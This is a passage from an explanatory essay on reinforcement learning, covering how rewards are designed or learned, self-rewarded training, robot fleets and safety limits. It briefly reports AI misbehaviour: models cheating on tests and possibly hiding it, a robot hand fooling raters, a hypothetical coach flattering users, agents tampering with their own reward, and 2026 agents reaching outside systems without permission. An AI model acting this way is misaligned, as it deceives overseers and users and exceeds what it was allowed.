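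These exploits occurred during tests, so they didn't earn the model any reward, but they would have in a training environment with the same flaws. Penalising the cheating that developers detect is only a partial solution, because a model can avoid the penalty by hiding its cheating as well as by working honestly. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

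### Learning the standard from people

For many tasks, people can recognise good work but can't write a formula or a test for it. A *preference model* learns from their comparisons. People see two outputs, A and B, and pick the better one. A network r then learns to score outputs so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The agent trains on r as its reward. Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. In another of their experiments, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it by what they saw through the camera, and it learned to win their approval by hovering between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it were grasping.

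Silver and Sutton object to this kind of reward because the rater judges an action without waiting for its consequences. They argue that an agent trained this way usually can't discover strategies that its raters underestimate. This seems right for medical advice or proposed experiments, where even an expert may not know what will work. It is less convincing for backflips, since someone who can't do one can still recognize a good one.

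### Having a language model write the reward

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, automated the trial and error of writing reward functions. GPT-4 received the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, then wrote 16 reward functions in Python. The system trained an agent with each one and scored the agents on a task measure, such as how far a robot ran. GPT-4 then received the best reward function and a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. After five rounds, Eureka's reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

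DrEureka, a 2024 successor, also had the language model choose how much to vary the simulator's physics during training. The resulting policy let a real four-legged robot balance on a yoga ball. SPADE's designer writes reward code too, as part of each environment.

Eureka lets a language model write the reward freely, but it selects among the resulting rewards using a task measure that people wrote. If that measure counts only distance, Eureka may select a reward that makes the robot lurch forward and fall. No adequate measure existed for a humanoid that had to run in a stable, natural way, so people watched the results and described what to change. The method saves designers the work of finding a reward that guides the robot towards the goal, but they still have to define the goal.

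### Letting a model mark its own answers

A language model can also train without an outside check on its answers. R-Zero's solver does this by treating its own most common answer as correct, a method that *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) calls self-rewarded training. Other methods instead reward the model for confidence, which they calculate from the probabilities it gives its own tokens.

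He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what majority voting does to a single question. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for departing from the previous policy. If the model learned all it could from one round of voting, the new probability would be

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

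With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way in each step. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, that on any one question the model converges on the answer to which it already gave the highest probability.

He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, using majority votes among its own answers as the reward. At first it matched or beat a copy trained with the true answers. Later its answers kept agreeing more often while accuracy fell. The researchers tuned five self-judged rewards and found that performance eventually got worse under nearly all settings. With the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

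The failures varied with the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favoured short answers, because each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting, but this reward can also fail. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained by majority vote on science questions learned to give 0 as its final answer to different problems. On one problem, its working reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0. It got full reward because all its attempts agreed.

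The early gains from voting would be hard to explain, though, if it only strengthened existing answers. A 2025 method called TTRL used votes to train a model on a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. After training, a single answer from the model was more accurate on average than a majority vote of 64 answers had been before. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the combined effect of many questions. Each training step adds up the adjustments from hundreds of questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. A question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong majority answer has little effect on its own question.

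The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they push the update in a common direction. Sixty-four errors of equal size add up to 64 times one error if they are identical, but only about 8 times if they are unrelated, because unrelated errors mostly cancel out. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting about 20% of the rewards in two ways. When they chose the rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction, with a cosine of about 1 to the update from true answers. When they marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right, the cosine fell to 0.29. It was slightly negative when they corrupted 31% of the rewards this way.

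In their measurements, the errors of majority voting were nearly as unrelated as random noise, while a preference model's errors were related because it tended to favour the same kind of response on every question. The cosine for the preference model's reward was still 0.98, so the harm in one step was small, but recurring errors can accumulate over many steps.

In practice, training on votes worked well, though not as well as training on true answers. After 20 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on single answers to the 500 problems had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. The difference was much larger for the majority of 64 answers, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Voting therefore mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would previously have reached by majority vote.

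These findings are compatible with the collapse that He and colleagues report, because the two teams studied different lengths of training. He and colleagues also saw information transfer between questions. In a small test, training the model on problems where it was mostly rewarded for wrong answers still led it to solve two other problems. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A model that answers 0 to everything is the extreme case, because it makes the same error on every question.

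Researchers have found ways to delay the decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority voting got sharply worse on all three models it tested, and that comparing answers across rephrased versions of a question was more stable. He et al. avoided collapse by training on small sets of problems, but for the long run they put more hope in checks that don't depend on the model's beliefs. For example, integrating a function can be hard, but a program can test a proposed answer by plugging in numbers. That test doesn't get less reliable as the model changes.

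### Measuring the consequences

Silver and Sutton also want to use this more independent kind of reward in ordinary life. Their examples of grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor and carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate change. People can supply grounded rewards too, as long as they report on consequences. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty is doing this, but an expert who approves the recipe is judging it before seeing the result.

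An accurate measurement can still be a poor reward. For example, exam results are good evidence of how well someone knows Spanish until a tutor starts teaching only the questions that come up in exams. Silver and Sutton propose a reward that combines several signals and changes with feedback, because no single signal will suit every user. Their idea has a precedent in earlier work on why a designer might give an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own objective.

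### The best reward may differ from the objective

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two functions that most reinforcement learning treats as one. The *fitness function* F scores an agent's whole life from the outside. The reward function r gives the agent the numbers it learns from. For a given agent and range of environments, the optimal reward is

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

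where h is the history that results when the agent learns with reward r in an environment drawn from that range. The agent tries to maximise r, and the search over rewards tries to maximise F.

In their first experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The obvious reward would be a point for not being hungry. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lives of 75,000 steps, and the best one was different:

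| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

The difference between the first two rows is a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank too much and ate too little.

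A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside boxes, and the agent could eat it only in the step just after opening a box. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less when the agent was beside a half-open box (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit. When the food appeared, they were ready to eat it at once, while agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn how.

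These rewards work better than fitness because the agents are limited. An agent that already knew the consequences of every action wouldn't need a penalty for thirst, since it could work out that drinking would allow it to eat. A learner with one short life benefits from a reward that has this knowledge built in. Singh, Lewis and colleagues use the same framework in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* to treat the intrinsic rewards of animals as products of evolutionary pressure. Play and exploration would then feel good because they helped ancestors to reproduce, even if an individual animal never benefits from them.

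So an agent's intrinsic reward can look nothing like the designer's objective that was used to select it. Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe this in *Strong Mitigation* as a search for good policies nested within a search for good rewards.

### A fitness coach with two levels

Silver and Sutton's proposal has the same two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a function of grounded signals. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the function. For a user who wants to get fitter, they suggest heart rate, sleep and steps as signals. A simple version (with invented numbers) could be

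r = w₁ · (fall in resting heart rate, in beats per minute) + w₂ · (extra hours of sleep a night) + w₃ · (thousands of extra steps a day)

The agent is considering two plans, and all the weights start at 1:

| | Long walks late at night | Shorter walks before dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate | 1 | 2 |
| Extra sleep | −1 | 0.5 |
| Extra steps, in thousands | 6 | 2 |
| Reward with weights 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
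| User's satisfaction, out of 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Reward with weights 1, 2, 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

At first the agent recommends late walks, because the extra steps outweigh the lost sleep. Over a few weeks, the user tries both late walks and walks before dinner, and is tired and unhappy with the late ones. The upper level then changes the weights so that the reward agrees with the user's ratings, and the agent switches to walks before dinner. Between ratings, the agent can learn from the tracker's readings every day without asking the user.

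In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that one could regard the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward, and the weighted function as an intrinsic reward that the agent constructs to maximise that feedback. In the terms of Singh and colleagues, the feedback corresponds to F and the weighted function to r. Unlike r in the 2009 experiments, which stays the same throughout each life, the coach's reward changes as it learns.

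The arrangement corrects a badly chosen weight, but the upper level also has weaknesses. An agent might learn to compliment users because they then give higher ratings, which would raise satisfaction without making anyone fitter. A user could also be happy with a plan that slowly damages their knees. The agent chooses the weights, but not the goal they serve. The user sets the standard, and the designers decide which signals are available and how ratings change the weights.

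### Could an agent choose its reward without an outside standard?

An agent with full control of its reward function could easily increase its reward. If the maximum reward is 1 per step, the agent could set r(s, a) = 1 for every state and action. Every policy would then have the same return, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

Whether an agent would make this change depends on how it compares the two reward functions. Suppose the corridor robot earns 2 per episode on average by going right, and it can switch to a function that gives it 100 for standing still. If it compares the rewards it would receive under each function, it will switch. If it judges both options by its present function, it will refuse, because a robot that stands still never visits a room and so scores 0. In that case, it will accept a new function only as a means to the goal set by its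 present one, much as a penalty for thirst is a means to eating.

An agent can't usefully choose a reward just by maximising the reward it is choosing. It needs a separate criterion. If it chose that criterion too, it needed another one to do so, and this regress has to stop at something the agent didn't choose.

The outside criterion that shapes a reward doesn't have to come from anyone with a goal. Nobody chose the rewards of animals, but they still came from outside the animals' own rewards, through natural selection. An animal that felt content whatever happened would not look for food, and it would leave fewer descendants than a hungry one. Natural selection therefore removes trivial rewards, although it has no goal or reward function of its own. In principle, programs that copied themselves and competed for computing power could acquire rewards in a similar way. In the experiments of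 Singh and colleagues, by contrast, people wrote the fitness function and a computer tried all the candidates.

In *homeostasis*, the regulation of the body's internal state, the standard seems to be inside the animal. An agent could receive −|T − 37|, where T is its temperature in degrees Celsius, so that it loses a point for every degree away from 37. This reward gives it a reason to find shelter, but it doesn't explain why the target is 37. If the agent could edit the target, it could set it to its current temperature and receive the maximum reward while freezing. Real bodies do change their targets, for instance during a fever, but through mechanisms that evolution shaped. The standard here is that some temperatures keep the animal alive and others kill it. We return later to whether that makes the goal the animal's own.

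Learned intrinsic rewards look like the best candidates for rewards that an agent makes for itself. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network to produce an agent's reward. The agent learned only from the network's output, while an outer loop adjusted the network to raise the agent's lifetime score. The resulting rewards encouraged useful exploration and also helped agents with a different learning algorithm. But the designers chose the lifetime score, so the objective ultimately came from them, as it does for the DiscoRL learning rule. Exploration bonuses written by hand come from designers even more directly.

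The argument shows that every choice of reward needs some standard that isn't in question at that moment, but the same standard doesn't have to stay in place forever. A person who cares about health, friends and work might give up a career ambition because it harms their health and friendships, and years later revise one of those goals in light of the others. Over a lifetime, all of the person's goals could change without a highest goal directing the process. An agent with several goals might do the same, although its starting goals would still come from somewhere. This is harder to imagine for an agent that combines all its goals into one number, because the rule for combining them acts as the highest standard.

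### Can one number express every goal?

Reinforcement learning assumes Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make this precise. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between histories. They also require the reward to be *Markov*, which means that it depends only on the most recent step and not on anything earlier. They then prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms:

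- **Completeness:** for any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or ranks them as equal.
- **Transitivity:** if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
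- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount γ, which depends only on that step and lies between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms are the classic ones for expected utility in economics, and the fifth is new. When all five hold, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ times the value of the rest.

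Reasonable goals can break these axioms. For example, someone who has no ranking between two careers violates completeness. If they found the careers equally good, a small pay rise in one would settle the choice, but it might not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can't express goals that contain incomparable options like these.

Limits on average harm can break independence. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible, with no more than one collision a day on average. A slow route gives 5 deliveries and 1 collision. A fast route gives 10 deliveries but 2 collisions, which exceeds the limit, so the slow route is better. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and stays at home if it lands heads. It then averages 2.5 deliveries and 0.5 collisions on the slow route, and 5 deliveries and 1 collision on the fast route.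 Both are within the limit, so the fast route is now better. No single reward can reproduce this reversal, because it would subtract a fixed amount for each collision. Bowling and colleagues discuss a more abstract case of the same kind.

The fifth axiom rules out some very simple tasks. For example, a robot might alternate between two streets whatever it does, and be able to keep left or right in each. Its task is to be consistent, keeping left in both streets or right in both. Its choice in one street doesn't affect what happens in the other, so the return of any policy is the sum of x for the first street and y for the second. Suppose that some Markov reward makes both consistent policies better than both policies that mix sides.

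1. Left-left must beat left-right. Both have the same first part, so y(left) > y(right).
2. Right-right must beat right-left. Both have the same first part again, so y(right) > y(left).

These contradict each other, so no such reward exists. Abel and colleagues also give the opposite case, in which the agent has to take a different action in each state, and mention a robot on a grid that may choose any direction but has to keep moving in it.

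The designer can solve the streets problem by including in the robot's state which side it kept to in the last street, then rewarding it for keeping to the same side. According to Bowling and colleagues, later work by Abel's team found that additions to the state can solve this kind of problem in general. The designer can also use several reward numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can pick out any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues note that goals that require several rewards violate at least one of the axioms.

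These limits therefore apply to particular formats for reward, and a designer who notices the problem can often change the format. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that, given a task in a small, fully specified environment, either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. In such cases, the designer has to know the agent's environment before writing the reward, which is difficult if the agent can choose or build its own.

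## How far does self-collected experience carry outside simulation?

A simulator resets as soon as an attempt ends, runs faster than real time, and can repeat a task as often as needed without breaking anything. It also records whether the agent succeeded. A robot in a kitchen has none of these advantages, so someone has to pick up dropped cups, judge whether the table is clean and repair the gripper.

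Robots collect experience too slowly for many of the methods described so far. Agent57's 78 billion frames of Atari come to about 41 years of play at the console's normal 60 frames a second, and 100 robots working day and night would need about five months to collect as much experience. Robots therefore have to learn from much less, and they also need substitutes for everything else a simulator provides.

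### From one room to four office buildings

*Fully autonomous real-world reinforcement learning with applications to mobile manipulation* (Orbik, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes ReLMM, a wheeled robot that learned to clear objects off the floor by doing the job, without a separate training phase in simulation. It practised grasping first and navigation later. The grasping network also estimated whether there was anything to grasp from where the robot stood, which helped the navigation policy skip empty areas. If the robot reached an object but failed to pick it up, this estimate could still show that the robot had driven to the right place.

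The team also wrote a controller by hand, which collected white balled-up socks well, but the white pattern on a carpet interfered with it. The learned policy eventually collected objects faster, though it had learned only one job, in rooms that people had set up.

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) let robots choose among many more jobs. Over seven months, 53 robots worked in four office buildings, with more than 20 running at once at peak. Each mobile robot drove to a spot near some objects, where one model described the scene and a language model proposed tasks. The language model then checked the proposals and matched them to a way of controlling the robot. One person supervised three to five mobile robots.

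| What controlled the robot | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted routine for picking things up | 73,293 | 21% |
| A person, remotely | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2, a learned policy | 936 | 4.7% |

People controlled the robots in 4% of the attempts but produced about 14% of the successes. RT-2 failed so often in these unfamiliar surroundings that the team used it less.

AutoRT's data slightly improved another policy, RT-1. After training on it, RT-1 picked up objects at unfamiliar heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from none, and succeeded at wiping in 3 of 10, up from 1. Training on only the human-controlled attempts gave no successes at unfamiliar heights, which suggests that the robots' own attempts contributed. AutoRT mainly aimed to collect varied data, and the robots did not improve as they collected it.

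In *Game On*, Zhang, Lampe and colleagues (2024) tried to connect choosing tasks with learning from them. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for several jobs that a human experimenter usually does. The model proposed tasks for a robot arm with three coloured blocks, broke each task into skills the arm already had, and judged from learning curves whether training had finished. All of this ran in simulation, on ten copies of the simulator at once.

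Adding 25,000 episodes collected this way improved the arm's existing skills and helped it learn to build pyramids. Gemini had never proposed a pyramid, but it often proposed towers, and some failed towers ended up as pyramids. The arm did not learn to build towers. Zhang and colleagues chose the new skills themselves and wrote a reward function for each, because they considered automatic rewards too easy to exploit. They also asked Gemini about the learning curves only after training had ended, and it sometimes mistook a temporary plateau for the end of learning.

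### Putting things back

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that every episode begins with a reset. A person usually has to reset a real robot, so collecting more data takes more human work. In *Towards Adaptive, Continual Embodied Agents*, Xu (2022) examines methods for *reset-free* learning, which aims to avoid these manual resets.

One method trains two policies so that each leaves the robot where the other can start. The forward policy might plug in a connector and the backward policy pull it out. With more tasks, a robot can choose whichever suits its current situation. If it drops an object while turning it over, for example, it can practise picking it up. Xu reports that a four-fingered robot hand learned several complex skills over hundreds of hours of continuous practice, and learned to recover from its failures.

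A third approach, the *reset game*, uses resets to make practice more varied. If the backward policy always returned a block to the same spot, the forward policy would only learn to move it from there. The backward policy therefore learns a range of skills that leave the robot in different situations.

These methods work only if the robot can undo what it has done. Suppose an arm makes one attempt a minute, and one attempt in 100 knocks a block off the table, where the arm can't reach it. The chance that the block is still on the table after eight hours is 0.99^480, or less than 1%. In practice, somebody has to be nearby, but one person can look after several robots if they rarely need help.

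### Telling success from failure

A robot also has to know when it has succeeded. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a network on human demonstrations to predict d(o, g), the number of steps left before a robot that sees o will reach goal g. These predictions provide both a success detector and a reward:

- success: d(o, g) ≤ s, where s is a very small number of steps
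- reward: r = d(o, g) − d(o′, g), where o′ is what the robot sees after its action

If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 37, the robot gets a reward of 3. If it drops a peg it was about to insert and the prediction jumps from 5 to 60, it gets −55.

This reward resembles the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which doesn't change which policies are best. With Φ = −d, the reward equals that bonus minus (1 − γ) · d(o′, g). The team used γ = 0.9, so at each step the robot in effect loses 0.1 points for every step remaining. It can therefore do better than its demonstrators by reaching the goal sooner, although it still learns to prefer situations that they handled well.

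The team tested this on real robots that push blocks around a table in response to instructions. Robots at three or four stations practised for about 20 hours per run, and success rates rose from around 62% to around 87%. The starting policy was about equally good whether it had learned from 20% or 80% of the available demonstrations, so practice helped far more than additional demonstrations did. One operator oversaw all the stations and only had to put back fallen blocks and shuffle the blocks if five minutes had passed since the last shuffle.

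The researchers then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which had not appeared in any of the robot data. After about eight hours of practice on two stations, success rose from 63% to 85%. The robots learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips, because pushing it elsewhere made it spin. The network that estimated their progress was trained on images and text from the web before it was trained on robot data. In simulated tests, networks without this web training produced much less useful rewards, especially when there were few demonstrations.

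A learned detector can only detect what its inputs show. In one simulated test, a robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end. The team therefore added a reward based on the simulator's own record of success. With a real socket, a sensor or a person would have had to check whether the peg was fully in.

People can also judge each attempt. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used human judgements to train robots from the company Physical Intelligence to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Their method, RECAP, works in four steps:

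1. The robot attempts the task, and people record whether it succeeded. Sometimes an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns to predict the return. Each step costs 1, as each tactic did for AlphaProof, and failure costs a large additional amount.
3. The system compares the outcome of each action with what the value network expected, and labels the action as positive or negative. It always labels human corrections as positive.
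4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with these labels as part of its input. When the robot goes to work, the label is set to "positive".

On the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, this more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Amin and colleagues explain that human corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for finer qualities such as speed. The robot's own attempts can help with those because they show which of its habits waste time.

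### Ninety-six robots

Robots can't run faster than real time, but many can practise at once. The largest experiment here is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained a shared policy on up to 96 two-armed robots. The five tasks included arranging flowers, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories into a box.

People did much of the early teaching. After training on human demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 36.3% of attempts on average. People then watched the robots and took over when they went wrong, and training on these corrections raised the average to 81.0%. After that, the robots learned only from actions they had produced themselves:

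1. Each robot attempts the task. An operator records success or failure and resets the scene.
2. Successful attempts go into a shared store, and the policy learns to imitate them.
3. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the end and searches the store for similar moments in successful attempts.
4. The policy then trains more often on those moments.

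The policy therefore learns what to do from its successes, and its failures determine what it practises most. Imitating successful attempts is close to the simplest version of reinforcement learning, because if success earns 1 and failure 0, only successful attempts change the policy.

Average success rose to 97.3% on two robots that had not contributed any training data. Human corrections added 44.7 percentage points, removing about 70% of the failures left after the demonstrations. The robots' own experience then added only 16.3 points but removed 86% of the remaining failures. The final policy also outperformed people controlling the robots remotely, by 16.7 points on average. People doing the tasks with their own hands would probably have been much harder to beat.

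More robots generally helped. In the phone-packing task, the starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time. Training with eight robots lowered the success rate, but training with 16 raised it to 86.7%, and training with 96 raised it to 98.3%. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. We can't tell from this experiment whether 16 robots would have done as well as 96 if they had practised six times as long. They would have collected as much data, but it might have been less varied, because even robots of the same model differ slightly.

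The team also tested its own version of RECAP, which averaged 11.5 points lower. This is only weak evidence against RECAP, since the team ran just one round of a method that can be repeated.

Large fleets also break down often. With 96 robots running, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted the affected robot while the others kept working, so faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. That is about 27 minutes of one robot's time per fault. If each fault had stopped the whole fleet for that long, the robots would have spent more time stopped than working. Software could restart a crashed program, but people had to repair hardware.

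### What the robots collected and what people supplied

| Work | Scale | Success before and after | Collected by the robots | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | 53 robots, 7 months | RT-1 at wiping: 10% → 30% | About 74,000 attempts | 3,060 remote-controlled attempts, the scripted routine, written rules, supervision |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 simulators, 40,000 episodes in two rounds | Higher rewards, but no towers | All 40,000 episodes | Reward functions, choice of new skills, worked examples for Gemini |
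| Ghasemipour and colleagues, blocks | 3 or 4 stations, about 20 hours a run | About 62% → 87% | Practice attempts, about 3% as many as in the full set of demonstrations | Demonstrations, the type of task, help with fallen blocks |
| The same team, banana | 2 stations, about 8 hours | About 63% → 85% | Practice attempts | The banana, the type of task, the earlier demonstrations |
| Amin and colleagues | Espresso test of 13 hours | Failures roughly halved on the hardest tasks | Attempts at each task | Demonstrations, corrections, success labels, the tasks |
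| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Up to 96 robots | 81.0% → 97.3% on average | All the actions used in the final stage | Earlier demonstrations and corrections, then success labels, resets, repairs and the tasks |

The robots with the highest success rates practised a few tasks that people had picked. AutoRT's robots had far more choice but mostly failed, partly because their tasks were so varied. Their 77,000 attempts covered over 6,650 different instructions, or about 12 attempts each, which leaves little chance to get good at any. Ahn and colleagues suggest developing data collection and the policy together, so that robots look for tasks just beyond their current ability. This is the same idea as choosing tasks of medium difficulty, but on a physical robot each attempt takes minutes and may need someone to tidy up.

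Nair (2022), in *Scalable Robot Learning*, describes robots that use a generative model to set their own goals, then practise reaching them and evaluate their own success. A person doesn't have to write each task or judge each attempt, but this method doesn't ensure that the goals are useful or safe to pursue.

### When a trial can't be undone

Nair also warns that the first phase of exploration can be unsafe on a real robot. In the earlier chain of 20 buttons, an agent with a count bonus could press up to 20 wrong buttons and start again unharmed each time. If a wrong button wrecked the robot, the first mistake would end its learning. An action is *irreversible* if the agent can't afterwards restore the earlier situation, and reset-free methods can't help with such actions.

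Researchers often describe safe behaviour as a *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost function c and a limit d to the usual definition, and the agent has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The cost is separate from the reward, so no amount of reward can make up for exceeding the limit. A common way to train such an agent is to give it the reward r − λc, where r is the original reward, c is the cost and λ is the weight on the cost. The training program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below.

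The earlier delivery robot is limited to one collision a day on average. In this example, the fast route still gives 10 deliveries and 2 collisions a day, but the slow one now gives 7 deliveries and half a collision. With λ = 0, the robot takes the fast route. With λ = 3, the fast route is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the slow one 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, so it switches. The best policy under this limit mixes the two routes. If the robot takes the fast route one day in three, it averages exactly one collision and 8 deliveries a day.

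A limit on the average, like this one, is better suited to minor damage such as scratched paint than to injuries. It also applies to the policy that training is meant to produce, not necessarily to the attempts made during training. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the risks has to collide to learn how often each route leads to collisions.

An agent can't learn purely by trial which trials are unacceptable, because the evidence would be the accident it is supposed to avoid. It needs some limit or knowledge before it starts, which could come from demonstrations, records of other robots' accidents, or a simulator, including a learned one if its predictions are good enough. It could also start with an assumption about how quickly things go wrong. For example, a gripper that has safely squeezed a cup with 5 newtons can cautiously try 6 if its designers have supplied a bound on how suddenly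 cups break. Without such an assumption, it can't infer from success at 5 newtons what will happen at 6.

Robots can learn about danger from near misses, as animals do from small accidents, provided that harm increases gradually and something registers the early signs as bad. A child who touches a warm stove learns to avoid a hot one because the touch hurts, and the child did not have to learn that pain is bad. Near misses don't help with dangers that come without warning, such as a chemical that seems harmless until it explodes.

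An accident-free record is limited evidence that a policy is safe. To be 95% confident that a policy causes a serious accident less than once in 10,000 attempts, we would need about 30,000 attempts without one. If each attempt took two and a half minutes, 96 robots could complete them in 13 hours, not counting resets. But the result would apply only to the policy tested, and each update could introduce a new danger.

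AutoRT limits its robots' tasks with rules written in advance, which Ahn and colleagues call a "robot constitution". The rules bar the language model from proposing tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, or that need two arms. In ordinary scenes, 88% of the proposed tasks were acceptable before the language model checked them and 93% afterwards. The check caught 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks. The system had chosen the other 14 for human operators, who refused to do them.

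The team then set up scenes designed to cause trouble, with sharp items, lifelike toy animals and people. Without the rules, only 9 of 50 proposals were safe and feasible. With the rules in both the proposing and the checking step, 25 of the 30 tasks that passed the check were safe and feasible. This was a large improvement, but five unsuitable tasks still passed, so supervision was still necessary.

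Human supervisors can stop a bad trial when the rules fail, but only after it has started. The operator in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments could end any attempt by hand, for example when a station got into a bad state. Amin and colleagues' robots carry out 50 commands a second, so one will complete 25 more before a person who reacts in half a second can stop it, and even more if that person is watching another robot.

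Agents that act through software also need limits set in advance. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing reached live outside systems without permission, and both companies paused some of their training, according to Anthropic's August statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the Associated Press's September report on OpenAI.

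## Is a reinforcement learning agent an embodied learner?

The robots that fold laundry have arms, cameras and grippers that can break. AlphaProof only reads and writes text. Yet both learned by acting and adjusting to the results, much as a child learns to stack blocks. The resemblance suggests an argument:

1. Embodied creatures learn by acting, sensing the results and adjusting to them.
2. Reinforcement learning agents do the same.
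3. So reinforcement learning agents learn as embodied creatures do.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else about having a body matters to learning. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have disputed that for decades, and they also disagree about what "embodied" means.

### Six meanings of "embodied"

Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, sorts the uses of "embodiment" into six groups. The broadest is *structural coupling*, for which Ziemke cites Quick and colleagues, who define a system as embodied in an environment if each can disturb the state of the other. The corridor robot qualifies because it opens doors and the rewards it finds change its policy. A granite outcrop in Antarctica also qualifies, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind.

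Here is how three learners fare under each meaning:

| Meaning | Requirement | AlphaProof | Laundry-folding robot | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | The system and its environment affect each other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Historical | The system's abilities come from past interaction with its environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical | A physical body, with sensors and motors in stricter versions | No | Yes | Yes |
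| Organism-like | A body with some of the form or senses of an organism | No | In part | Yes |
| Living | A body that produces and maintains itself | No | No | Yes |
| Social | Postures and expressions that affect dealings with others | No | No | Yes |

AlphaProof's "yes" in the second row relies on Alexander Riegler's definition, quoted by Ziemke, under which a system is embodied if it has become competent in the environment where it developed. Riegler allows that programs can qualify if they result from self-organisation rather than explicit design. AlphaProof is a mixed case, since people designed its network and training but not the proofs it learned to find. In *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, Riegler (2002) also complains that nobody seems able to define embodiment without including trivial cases.

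The argument's conclusion is therefore true on the weakest meanings of "embodied" and false if embodied learners have to be alive. A more useful question is what a body contributes to learning. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot that Lund, Webb and Hallam built to model how crickets steer towards a sound. Its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the processing needed to pick out the right frequencies. A program could presumably do the extra processing, so the example shows that a suitable body can make a problem easier, but not that a learner must have one.

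### Dreyfus on similarity

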